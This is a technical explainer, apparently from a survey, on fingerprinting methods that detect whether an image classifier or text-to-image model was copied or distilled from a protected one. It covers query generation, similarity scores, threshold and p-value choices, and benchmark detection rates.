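A tester who doesn't have a teacher's weights can't compute adversarial examples on it, so Shi and colleagues build the queries from the student. They train a second network to generate pictures that the student classifies confidently, send them to the student and to every candidate teacher, and name the candidate whose answers are closest to the student's. They reason that if teacher and student have both overfitted to an input, their shared behaviour on it is strong evidence of distillation. The pictures should therefore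 resemble the student's training data, which the tester doesn't have.

### What a network stores about its training data

Random pixels are easy to adjust until a classifier labels them "cat" with high confidence, but the result looks nothing like a photograph of a cat. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) measured how poorly such pictures replace real data. It used pictures made from a ResNet-34 teacher, which was 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, to distil a student. With pictures optimised only for their labels, the student reached 13.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Adding a penalty on unnaturally rough pictures raised this to 30.0%.

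Batch-normalisation layers store running means and variances, which are published with the weights. A network with many such layers therefore contains a statistical summary of its training pictures, from simple textures in the early layers to whole objects in the late ones. When Yin and colleagues also required the synthetic pictures to reproduce these means and variances, the student's accuracy rose to 91.4%.

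*Diversifying Sample Generation for Accurate Data-Free Quantization* (2021) points out that real images deviate from the averages stored in a network, while synthetic ones fit them too closely and are too similar to each other. This similarity could also weaken a fingerprint, because a hundred near-identical queries provide little more evidence than one.

### Training the generator

Yin and colleagues optimised the pixels of each picture directly. Shi and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a class label into a picture. *SynQ* (2026) traces this approach to data-free quantisation, which means compressing a network without access to its training data. The GDFQ method introduced a generator with the two losses below in 2020, and Qimera added mixing of the generator's inputs in 2021.

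The generator $G_\phi$ has weights $\phi$. For each label $y_i$, a linear layer $e$ combines the label with a random vector $z_i$ to give a latent code, and the generator turns a mixture of these codes into a picture:

$$\hat{x} = G_\phi\left(\sum_i w_i\, e(z_i, y_i)\right)$$

The random weights $w_i$ are positive and sum to one. Mixtures combine two codes on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, and the generator receives a mixture 40% of the time. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise

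$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell_{\text{hard}}(g_\theta(\hat{x}), y_i) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BNS}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the fixed student $g_\theta$. If the target is "cat", the term is 0.11 when the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives 0.1. For a target of 70% cat and 30% dog, the term is lowest when the student's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

The second term compares a batch of generated pictures with the stored statistics:

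$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BNS}} = \sum_l \|\hat{\mu}_l - \mu_l\|_2^2 + \|\hat{v}_l - v_l\|_2^2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $v_l$ are the mean and variance stored in batch-normalisation layer $l$, and $\hat{\mu}_l$ and $\hat{v}_l$ are those of the generated batch. If a layer has one feature with stored mean 2 and variance 1, a batch with mean 5 and variance 4 adds $(5-2)^2 + (4-1)^2 = 18$ to the loss. The batch adds nothing only if it matches both stored values.

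The tester needs the student's weights for both terms. The search doesn't use the candidates, so the same set of pictures works for all of them. After training the generator, the tester stops mixing and generates pictures for one label at a time. The generator trains on a single graphics processor, and the experiments use at most 100 pictures. This takes far less compute than training 36 extra classifiers to find conferrable examples.

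The recipe depends on the student having batch-normalisation layers, as all six architectures in Shi's classification experiments do. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation processes each picture separately and stores no running statistics, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BNS}}$ has nothing to match.

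He and colleagues also tested which layers matter. Matching only the deepest block of layers worked nearly as well as matching all of them, while matching shallow blocks hardly helped. They concluded that the useful information concerns the content of the pictures rather than their texture. Their replacement for this matching gets that content from outside the network, using written descriptions of each class and the assumption that objects tend to be near the centre of a picture. They use it to train students, but a tester could try it on a suspect without batch normalisation.

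### Comparing the answers

The first score compares the output probabilities one picture at a time. For each of the $N$ pictures $x_n$, the tester computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate $f^{(k)}$ from the student, takes its reciprocal, and averages:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{D_{\text{KL}}\left(g_\theta(x_n)\,\|\,f^{(k)}(x_n)\right) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the student gives "cat", "dog" and "ship" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Candidate A gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a divergence of about 0.027, and candidate B gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a divergence of about 0.20. All three models answer "cat", so labels alone would not distinguish the candidates, but A scores about 37 and B about 5.

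Averaging reciprocals gives the most weight to the pictures on which two models agree almost exactly. A candidate with divergences of 0.01, 1 and 1 on three pictures scores 34, while one with a divergence of 0.1 on all three scores 10, although its average divergence is much lower. This weighting suits a search for inputs that both models have overfitted, but a few chance agreements can decide the result.

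The second score, aligned cosine similarity, looks for a common pattern across the whole set of pictures. Let $G$ and $F$ be tables of the student's and candidate's logits, with one row per picture and one column per class. The matrix $H$ subtracts each column's average. The tester then finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the candidate's table closest to the student's, and averages the cosine of the angle between matching rows:

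$$\text{ACS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\left((HG)_n,\ (HFR)_n\right), \qquad R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|HG - HFR\|_F$$

For example, suppose the student's rows for two pictures, after centring, are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the candidate's are (0, 3) and (0, −3). A quarter turn lines up their directions exactly, so the score is 1. The score depends only on how the pictures are arranged relative to one another, not on the size of the logits or which classes they belong to. It needs at least two pictures, because centring a single row leaves all zeros.

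The first score requires a candidate's full probabilities and the second requires its logits, so its label alone is not enough for either. An owner can read these outputs from their own model but may not get them from a rival candidate's interface.

### Results on image classifiers

On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained four teachers with different architectures and distilled each into students of all four architectures using three distillation methods, which gave 48 students. The candidates were always the same four teachers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On ImageNet, they distilled three public classifiers into 27 students on a subset of 100 classes. Guessing among the three teachers would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the share of students for which the test identified the right teacher, by number of pictures.

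| Pictures and score | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic, inverse KL | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic, aligned cosine | – | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, real training pictures, inverse KL | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, synthetic, inverse KL | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, synthetic, aligned cosine | – | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
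| ImageNet, real training pictures, inverse KL | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Averaged over these numbers of pictures, the inverse-KL score was right for 81% of students on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet. The aligned cosine score averaged 83% and 67%, but its average leaves out the hardest case, a single picture. Over the other four cases, the inverse-KL score averages about 86% and 70%, slightly better than the aligned cosine score.

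On CIFAR-10, synthetic images worked better than real training data when there were few of them, but real data worked better with 100 images. On ImageNet, real data worked better at every number of images tested. The inverse-KL score on CIFAR-10 hardly improved after ten synthetic images but kept improving with more real ones, perhaps because the synthetic images were similar to one another.

Shi and colleagues' headline results are relative improvements of 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet over the strongest alternative. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 (31 percentage points) and from 0.39 to 0.67 on ImageNet (28 points).

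The alternatives were also weak. They used random noise as queries, and most performed at or near chance on ImageNet. The strongest filtered the noise with a classifier meant to recognise pictures resembling training data. But Shi and colleagues trained this classifier on randomly assigned "train" and "test" labels, so its selection was essentially arbitrary. Even so, with 100 of these pictures and a different similarity score, the right teacher ranked first for 72% of CIFAR-10 students.

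The choice of queries affected accuracy much more than the choice of score. With the aligned cosine score, replacing filtered noise with synthetic pictures raised average accuracy from 0.56 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.67 on ImageNet. Replacing that score with a standard similarity index lowered accuracy by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the test tended to fail when a ResNet-18 student was distilled from one of the two larger teachers, ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-50. It attributed the student to the ResNet-18 teacher instead, which suggests that the score partly reflects similarity in architecture. This is a serious weakness, since people usually distil a large model into a smaller one with a different design.

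### Text-to-image models

The same approach works on text-to-image models, with different queries and scores. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. During training, developers commonly blank out around 5% of the prompts so the model also learns to draw from an empty prompt. Shi and colleagues use the empty prompt as their only query and vary the noise, so they need no generator.

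The test covered ten public students of three teachers: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt. For each starting noise, the student's picture was compared with each candidate teacher's using LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look. The method identified the right teacher 89% of the time with one comparison and every time with 50. Its accuracy averaged 96% over the five query counts, against 80% for the best alternative, so the published gain of 20% is again relative and amounts to 16 percentage points.

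This task was easier than catching an unauthorised copy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the students' distillation had included the empty prompt. Three of the ten students were also partly copies of their teacher's weights, because they were made by removing blocks from the teacher and distilling the remainder. One of these three had a similarity of 0.69 to its true teacher and at most 0.28 to the other teachers. The match was much less distinct for a student of SDXL that generates an image in a single step, which had a similarity of 0.24 to SDXL and 0.22 to PixArt.

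The comparison also requires both models to start from the same noise, which an ordinary commercial interface doesn't allow. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, count control of the noise as white-box access. For black-box access, they look for prompts on which the protected model produces nearly the same picture whatever the noise, and check whether the suspect does the same. Shi's three teachers can all be downloaded, so the tester could set their noise. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that the test would work on a teacher behind an ordinary commercial interface.

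### A forced choice always names someone

Choosing the highest score avoids the need for a threshold, but the test then always selects a candidate, even if the student learned from a model missing from the list or had no teacher. The true teacher was on the list in every experiment above. An accuracy of 0.89 therefore means that the test can usually pick the right one of four suspects when one of them is known to be responsible, and accusers rarely know that. Chen's test for copied layers does have a threshold, so it can return "none of these".

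The reported AUC suggests that adding a threshold to the classifier test would not be simple. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the aligned cosine score has an accuracy of 0.89 but an AUC of only 0.77. Shi and colleagues describe computing an AUC for each student and then averaging, but that method would give 1.0 for every student whose true teacher came first, so the average could not be lower than the accuracy. Presumably they pooled scores from different students instead. If so, the scores rank each student's candidates well but are not comparable between students, and a single threshold would work badly for some of them. The inverse-KL score looks more promising, with an AUC of 0.94.

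Shi and colleagues tested a yes-or-no version, but only on text-to-image models. They paired each of the ten students with its true teacher and with two wrong ones, which gave 10 true pairs and 20 false ones. For each pair, they tested whether the two models' outputs were statistically independent, and counted the pair as distillation if the p-value was below 0.05. With 50 queries, 86% of the verdicts were right, compared with 67% for answering "no" to every pair.

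With 100 queries, accuracy fell to 80%, even though the AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. The accuracies and F1 scores together imply roughly one false positive among the 20 false pairs with 10 queries, two or three with 50, and five with 100. This is probably because two unrelated models produce slightly related pictures from the same noise. With enough queries, even a slight relation becomes statistically significant, so a fixed cut-off of 0.05 flags more false pairs. Testers would instead have to set the threshold using models of known origin. All ten students had a teacher, so the experiment can't show how often the test would flag a model without one.

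Researchers have since added a "none of these" answer for language models, but the threshold for giving it doesn't always work for new teachers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell to 60.5% on students of a teacher they had left out when setting the threshold. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports better results, with no false attributions for 19 mathematics student models when the true teacher was removed from the list.

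### When the teacher's influence is weak

The students in the classification experiments learned only from their teachers, without true labels ($\lambda = 1$ in the distillation loss), so the teachers' influence was as strong as possible. Two of the three distillation methods also trained the students on features from the teachers' hidden layers, which someone with only query access could not do in the same way. Detection was more accurate for ordinary distillation, which uses only the teacher's outputs, than for the two methods that used hidden layers.

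Shi and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ and compared each student with its teacher and with an independent network that had the student's architecture. When $\lambda$ was below about 0.5, the student's answers could be at least as far from its teacher's as from the independent network's. The test fails in this range because an independent network with the student's architecture can outscore the true teacher. As $\lambda$ rose above 0.5, the student's answers moved reliably closer to its teacher's.

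The test therefore works best against a thief who has only unlabelled pictures. A developer with plenty of labelled data can give the teacher's answers less than half the weight in training, still gain something from them, and probably go undetected.

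## Turning answers into a verdict

A student that gave its teacher's answers little weight in training differs only slightly from an independent model. Whether a test detects the difference depends on how the tester compares the suspect's answers with the teacher's, and how similar they must be before the tester flags the suspect. The inverse-KL and aligned cosine scores use every output probability or logit. Other comparisons need less access, or allow the suspect to have different classes, but discard some of this information.

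### Counting matching labels

The simplest comparison counts the queries on which the two models disagree. For queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the Hamming distance between the protected model $f$ and the suspect $g$ is

$$d_H(f, g) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. IPGuard's matching rate is one minus this distance. The tester needs only a label for each query, but the two models must have the same list of classes.

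On ordinary pictures, two good classifiers agree most of the time simply because both are right. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose using only pictures that the protected model gets wrong. Let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the accuracies of the protected model and the suspect, and let $\delta$ be the share of all pictures on which they disagree. On the protected model's errors, the share on which they disagree, $\delta_C$, satisfies

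$$\delta_C \geq \frac{\delta - (1 - \alpha')}{1 - \alpha}$$

When the protected model is right, the suspect disagrees only if it is wrong, which happens on at most $1 - \alpha'$ of all pictures. Any further disagreement must fall on the protected model's errors. Suppose both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of pictures. At least 5 of those 15 percentage points then fall on the 10% of pictures that the protected model gets wrong. A random picture from that 10% therefore separates the models at least half the time, compared with 15% of the time for a random picture from the whole set.

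### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Counting labels fails if a thief retrains the copy for new classes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, avoid the problem by comparing each model's answers with its own answers to other queries. Their queries come in pairs, each consisting of an ordinary picture $x_i$ and an adversarial version of it, $x_i'$. For each pair, the tester records how far apart the model's two outputs are:

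$$v_i = 1 - \cos\left(f(x_i),\ f(x_i')\right)$$

These numbers form the model's decision distance vector. The final score is the cosine similarity between the protected model's vector and the suspect's. Each vector has one entry per pair, so the tester can compare them even if the models have different numbers of classes.

With two pairs, the protected model's vector could be (0.9, 0.1) if the adversarial change alters its output a lot for the first picture and very little for the second. A suspect with the vector (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.99, and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.22. But the entries are never negative, so two unrelated models that both react strongly to every adversarial picture also score close to 1. The tester therefore needs to know how independent models score in order to interpret a high score.

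Li and colleagues tested 144 pairs of related image classifiers. They counted a pair as recognised if it scored higher than all 71 reference pairs, in which an unrelated model replaced one of the two. The method recognised 132 pairs, or 91.7%. It missed all 12 copies that had a different architecture and had learned only from the protected model's outputs. It recognised the distilled copies, which had the protected model's architecture and had also learned from its internal features.

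Guan and colleagues extend the comparison from chosen pairs to every pair of queries. In their method, SAC, the tester builds a matrix for each model from its outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and measures the average difference between the two matrices:

$$C_{ij} = \cos(o_i, o_j), \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|C_{ij}^{\,f} - C_{ij}^{\,g}\right|$$

Guan and colleagues also try a version in which the similarity falls off with the squared distance between the outputs.

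The invented answers below show how the matrix and the label count can identify different suspects as the copy. Suspect A is a copy whose maker replaced its classes with types of flowers, and suspect B is an independent model.

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | cat | cat | dog | dog | ship | ship |
| Suspect A | rose | rose | tulip | tulip | daisy | daisy |
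| Suspect B | cat | dog | dog | ship | ship | cat |

Suspect A matches none of the protected model's labels, while suspect B matches three of the six. The matrix has a 1 where two queries receive the same label and a 0 where they don't. Suspect A groups the queries exactly as the protected model does, so its distance is zero. Suspect B groups query 1 with 6, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5, which changes 12 of the 36 entries and gives a distance of 0.33. Comparing matrices therefore correctly identifies suspect A as the copy, whereas counting matching labels would have implicated suspect B, which is independent. A real copy would preserve the grouping less exactly, because retraining it to classify flowers changes which pictures it treats as alike.

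If the suspect returns only labels, Guan and colleagues replace each label with smoothed probabilities, giving most of the probability to the reported class and dividing the rest equally among the others. The cosine between two outputs then has one value if their labels match and another if they differ, so smoothing adds no information beyond which queries share a label. The size of the distance also depends on the number of classes. Two unrelated models differ on about 18% of the entries with ten equally common labels, but on only about 2% with a hundred. A threshold that works for one task can therefore be useless for another.

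The choice of queries still matters, because most competent models group easy pictures in the same way. Guan and colleagues use the misclassified pictures described earlier, along with pictures made by pasting a patch of one picture into another (CutMix) and flipping the result. These queries need no extra trained models, and the method takes 4.45 seconds on CIFAR-10.

### Mutual information on ordinary pictures

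Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, use unaltered pictures and measure whether the two models have trouble with the same ones. For each picture, they record where the correct class comes in a model's top $k$ labels, with 0 if it is missing. With $k = 1$, this record shows only whether the model was right. Let $Y$ be the protected model's record and $Z$ the suspect's. Their distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Y; Z)}{\min(H(Y), H(Z))}, \qquad I(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} P(y,z) \log \frac{P(y,z)}{P(y)\,P(z)}$$

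where $P$ is the frequency of each result among the queries. The entropy $H$ measures how varied a record is, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one record reveals about the other.

Suppose each model is right on 50 of 100 pictures. If both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 45, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the distance is 0.47. If both are right on 25 and both are wrong on 25, one model's record doesn't help predict the other's, and the distance is 1. An exact copy has a distance of 0. The method needs only labels, but it ignores which wrong label a model gave. Two models that both label a wolf "sofa" count the same as two that label it "sofa" and "bridge", although the first case is much better evidence of copying.

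Maho and colleagues tested 35 public ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 altered versions of them. With 100 randomly chosen pictures and a false positive rate of 5%, the test recognised 79% of the altered versions. It recognised 91% when 70% of the pictures were ones the original model got wrong, and 95% when the researchers chose the pictures on which known models disagreed most.

With 100 queries, the method did slightly worse when the suspect returned five labels than when it returned one. There are four combinations of right and wrong for $k = 1$ but 36 combinations of ranks for $k = 5$, and 100 answers are too few to estimate 36 frequencies well. The altered versions came from changes such as pruning, fine-tuning and adding noise to the input. Maho and colleagues assumed that the thief could not retrain a model extensively, so these results don't show whether the method can detect distilled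 students.

If the suspect must be one of a known list of models, the tester needs no statistics. The tester can send a picture, eliminate every model that would have answered differently, and repeat. In successful tests on the 1,081 classifiers, Maho and colleagues needed at most three pictures to confirm or reject a suspected origin. If the suspect has been altered in a way the tester has never seen, the first changed answer may eliminate the true origin.

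### Which parts of a picture matter

Two models can give the same answer while relying on different parts of a picture. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares models on this basis. LIME is a standard method for explaining individual predictions. It divides a picture into segments, hides various combinations of them, and fits a linear formula to the model's output for each class:

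$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_j w_j m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so the weight $w_j$ measures how much that segment contributes.

For example, a picture of a cat might be split into two segments, the cat and the background. The protected model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the cat, 0.2 with only the background, and 0.1 with neither. The weights are therefore 0.7 for the cat and 0.1 for the background. An independent model might also give 0.9 for the full picture but have weights of 0.3 and 0.5, in which case the cosine distance between the two models' weights is 0.37.

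The full method, Zest, joins the weights from many reference pictures into one long list per model and takes the cosine distance between the lists. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) gives Zest's default settings as 128 reference pictures with 1,000 altered versions of each, or 128,000 queries. It also notes that Zest doesn't work if the suspect model returns only labels.

### Verifiers trained with the queries

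Peng and colleagues trained an encoder to compare models after they had chosen the queries. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaV*, train the queries and the comparison together. A small network, the verifier $V$, receives the suspect's outputs for all $N$ queries and returns the probability that the suspect is derived:

$$p_+ = V\left(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_N)\right)$$

The owner prepares a group of derived models and a group of independent ones. The owner then trains both the verifier's weights and the pixels of the queries so that $p_+$ is high for the derived models and low for the independent ones. The tester flags a suspect if $p_+$ exceeds a threshold.

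MetaV doesn't use decision boundaries, so it also works on models that predict a number or generate data. However, the suspect's outputs must have the same dimensions as the protected model's, so MetaV can't test most copies with new classes. In a test on a classifier for skin cancer, MetaV gave the right verdict on all 70 suspects.

Training everything together makes overfitting likely. For 100 queries to a CIFAR-100 classifier, the queries alone have 307,200 adjustable pixel values, while the owner may have only a handful of models to learn from. In *LiteGuard*, Yang and colleagues give each query its own verifier and train each pair separately. The verifier is a single weighted sum of the model's outputs, passed through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1:

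$$v_i(g) = \sigma\left(\langle w_i,\ g(x_i) \rangle\right), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i(g)$$

For example, with weights of (2, −1, −1), this verifier gives 0.75 to a suspect with output probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.40 to one with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Each pair has 3,072 pixel values and 100 weights to learn. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the verifier's output and the correct verdict, which is 1 for the protected model and its derivatives and 0 for independent models.

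Yang and colleagues tested both schemes on 91 derived and 100 independent models for each of five tasks. The owner had only one fully trained model in each group, and LiteGuard added snapshots from training. The table gives the AUC.

| Task | MetaV | LiteGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.676 | 0.936 |
| Predicting a protein property | 0.824 | 0.902 |
| Generating housing records | 0.783 | 0.977 |
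| Predicting molecular properties | 0.598 | 0.803 |
| Generating weather records | 0.854 | 0.971 |

These conditions put MetaV at a disadvantage, since it is designed for large and varied groups of models. But the separate verifiers clearly helped. On CIFAR-100, giving MetaV a separate verifier for each query raised its AUC from 0.676 to 0.793, and giving LiteGuard MetaV's shared verifier lowered its AUC from 0.936 to 0.809. LiteGuard's AUC was 0.853 when each group of 50 queries shared a verifier. Adding layers to the verifiers also lowered the AUC, from 0.803 with one layer to 0.725 with four on the molecular task.

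As with AnaFP, the overall figures say little about distillation, because only 15 of the 91 derived models in each test were distilled.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and the tester has to choose a threshold for it. Li and colleagues collect reference models that do the same task but do not derive from the protected model, and use the highest score among them. If an honest suspect is comparable to the $n$ reference models, all $n + 1$ models are equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the suspect exceeds the threshold is then

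$$\frac{1}{n + 1}$$

or 10% with nine reference models and 1% with 99.

Guan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold halfway between the average distance for independent models and the average for adversarially trained copies. This is simple, but it doesn't account for how much the distances vary within each group, so it doesn't guarantee a particular false positive rate.

*Zest Model Distance*, the instructions published with the code for Zest, recommends training at least five pairs of unrelated models with the same architectures and data as the two models in question. The tester divides the measured distance by the average distance for these pairs, and may call the models related if the result is below 1. Taken literally, this rule would wrongly flag about half of all unrelated pairs, because about half are closer than the average. Dividing by the average puts distances on a common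 scale, but the threshold has to be well below 1.

A tester can also combine several scores. According to the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a scheme called DeepJudge sets a separate threshold for each of its measures and flags a suspect model that meets more than half of them. This vote can reduce the effect of one badly chosen measure. But agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than it may appear, because an independent model that happens to resemble the protected one is likely to meet several thresholds at once.

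### What a hundred queries are worth

Suppose a derived model agrees with the protected model on 85% of queries and an independent one on 45%. The tester sends 100 queries and flags any suspect with more than 65 matches. If every answer is an independent draw, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of flagging the independent model is

$$\sum_{k=66}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.45^k\, 0.55^{100-k} \approx 0.000019$$

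or about 1 in 53,000. The chance of missing the derived model is about 1 in 1.7 million.

The first problem with this calculation is that queries often resemble one another. If the 100 queries are 20 groups of five near-identical pictures, and a model always treats the five in a group alike, the tester has only 20 independent answers. More than 65% of 20 means at least 14, and an independent model reaches that number 2.1% of the time, or about once in 47 tests.

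Real queries are rarely so repetitive, but even a slight correlation matters. If any two matches have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ queries are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.05$, 100 queries are worth about 17, and no number of queries can be worth more than 20. In Godinot's comparisons, most schemes stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. ModelDiff and SAC even got worse between 100 and 400, perhaps because a larger set contains more pairs that every model treats alike.

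The second problem is that 45% is an average over independent models. Suppose half of them match on 30% of queries and half on 60%. A model in the second half exceeds 65 matches about 13% of the time, so the overall false positive rate is about 6.5%, even if the queries are unrelated to one another. If some independent models match on 70%, sending more queries makes the test more likely to flag them.

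The same problem limits majority voting. Godinot and colleagues suggest repeating their test on several of the protected model's errors and taking a majority vote, which quickly reduces the risk of a wrong verdict under favourable conditions. But almost every large vote would wrongly flag an independent model as stolen if it repeats 60% of the protected model's errors.

Test collections differ greatly in how much their models vary. Godinot and colleagues measured how often two models disagreed on inputs that the first one got wrong. By this measure, related and unrelated pairs were well separated in Guan's collection but overlapped considerably in Li's. An error rate calculated from Guan's collection would therefore be too low for suspects like those in Li's.

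### When a p-value is justified

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that a stated null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis that a suspect is guessing is nearly useless here. On a ten-class task, a guesser matches on 10% of queries on average, so the chance that it matches on 45 or more out of 100 is below one in a billion billion. But an average independent model in the example also matches on 45, so ruling out guessing does not show that the suspect is a copy.

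Maho and colleagues use a more demanding null hypothesis, that the suspect's answers are statistically independent of the protected model's. The alternative is that the suspect's answers are a noisy version of the protected model's. If the tester knew the probability of each answer under both hypotheses, the best test would sum the log of their ratio over all queries. But the tester doesn't know how the thief altered the model, so Maho and colleagues use mutual information instead.

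Even this hypothesis is false for many models that weren't copied, because many of the same pictures are hard for separately trained networks. With enough queries, a test of independence will detect this dependence, much as it did in Shi's tests on text-to-image models. Maho and colleagues found that choosing difficult pictures brought unrelated models closer to independence. They also set their threshold from measured distances between unrelated models, which doesn't require the hypothesis to be exactly true. They had 36,754 such comparisons, but all came from the same 35 original networks, so the 5% false positive rate is less certain than it would be with that many independent comparisons.

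The null hypothesis that matters to an owner is that somebody built the suspect independently. Reference models allow a direct test of it. If $r$ of the $n$ reference models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{n + 1}$$

If the suspect scores higher than all 19 reference models, its rank-based p-value is 1/(19 + 1), or 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with 19 reference models, so sending more queries cannot reduce it further, but training more reference models can.

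This p-value is valid only if the reference models are comparable to an honest suspect. If the suspect's maker fine-tuned a public model that the owner also used, reference models trained from scratch will score too low, and the p-value will be too small. The owner must also use reference models that weren't used to craft the queries. MetaV, LiteGuard and conferrable examples all adjust their queries until a particular group of independent models fails to match, so those models score lower than a new independent model would.

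A tester can properly use the binomial calculation to measure the uncertainty about one suspect's matching rate. Suppose the tester draws the queries independently from a fixed procedure, and large tests on reference models have never found a rate above 65%. If a suspect matches on 85 of 100 queries, the tester can be confident that its rate is above 65%, because a model with a true rate of 65% would have only about a 7 in a million chance of matching on at least 85. An honest model might also have so high a rate, and how confidently the tester can rule that out depends on how many reference models they tried and how varied those models were.

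## How well the schemes catch stolen and distilled models

Researchers measure a scheme's error rates on a benchmark made up of pairs of models whose origins are known. The pair is positive if one model derives from the other and negative if the two are unrelated. For each pair, the scheme makes a fingerprint for the protected model and uses it to score the other model. The researchers then count how many pairs of each kind the scheme flags.

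Godinot and colleagues compared schemes on two such collections, ModelReuse and SACBench. Li and colleagues built ModelReuse to test ModelDiff. SACBench is what Godinot and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 models that Guan and colleagues built to test SAC.

### What the two collections contain

ModelReuse has 114 models. It starts from two public networks, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues adapted each network to two new tasks, recognising 102 kinds of flower and 120 breeds of dog. They fine-tuned the last tenth, the last half or all of the layers, which gave 12 adapted models. They then made six copies of each adapted model. They made three by pruning 20%, 50% or 80% of the weights, a fourth by quantisation, and a fifth by distillation into the same architecture. For the sixth, they trained the other architecture on the adapted model's outputs,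 which they call stealing.

The remaining 28 models are the independent ones. Li and colleagues trained both architectures from scratch on each task, then made further versions with the same techniques they had used for the copies. Many of the 28 are therefore variants of one another.

SACBench covers a single task. Its protected model labels 87.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The copies come from fine-tuning, pruning, transfer to other pictures, and extraction from labels or probabilities. Some copies extracted from labels also went through adversarial training. Copies extracted without it have average accuracies of 81% to 87%, depending on the architecture, so a thief would find most of them useful. SACBench has 20 independent models, so a false positive rate of 5% means that one of them was wrongly flagged as a copy.

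### Detection rates with 100 queries

Godinot and colleagues reimplemented IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and Zest, and recombined their parts into about a hundred new schemes, many of which did worse than the originals. The table shows the share of derived models that each original scheme caught with 100 queries and a false positive rate below 5%, averaged over five runs. It also includes results for a test on randomly chosen pictures and a simple baseline that uses only the protected model's mistakes.

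| Scheme | Exact, quantised or fine-tuned copy | Transferred | Pruned | Trained on probabilities | Trained on labels | Trained on labels, then adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 0.93–1.00 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| IPGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| ModelDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Zest | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
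| SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Natural mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Copies that keep the protected model's weights are easy to catch. Every scheme recognised all the exact and fine-tuned copies, and even random pictures were enough to catch 93% of the quantised ones. Godinot and colleagues regard these cases as solved, so catching such copies is only weak evidence of a new scheme's value.

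Copies trained only on a model's answers are much harder to catch. At this false positive rate, flagging models at random would catch 5% of them. Of the copies trained on labels, random pictures caught 7%, IPGuard 12% and ModelDiff 14%, which is little better than chance. SAC did best but still missed about two in five. IPGuard caught only 2% of adversarially trained copies, fewer than random flagging would.

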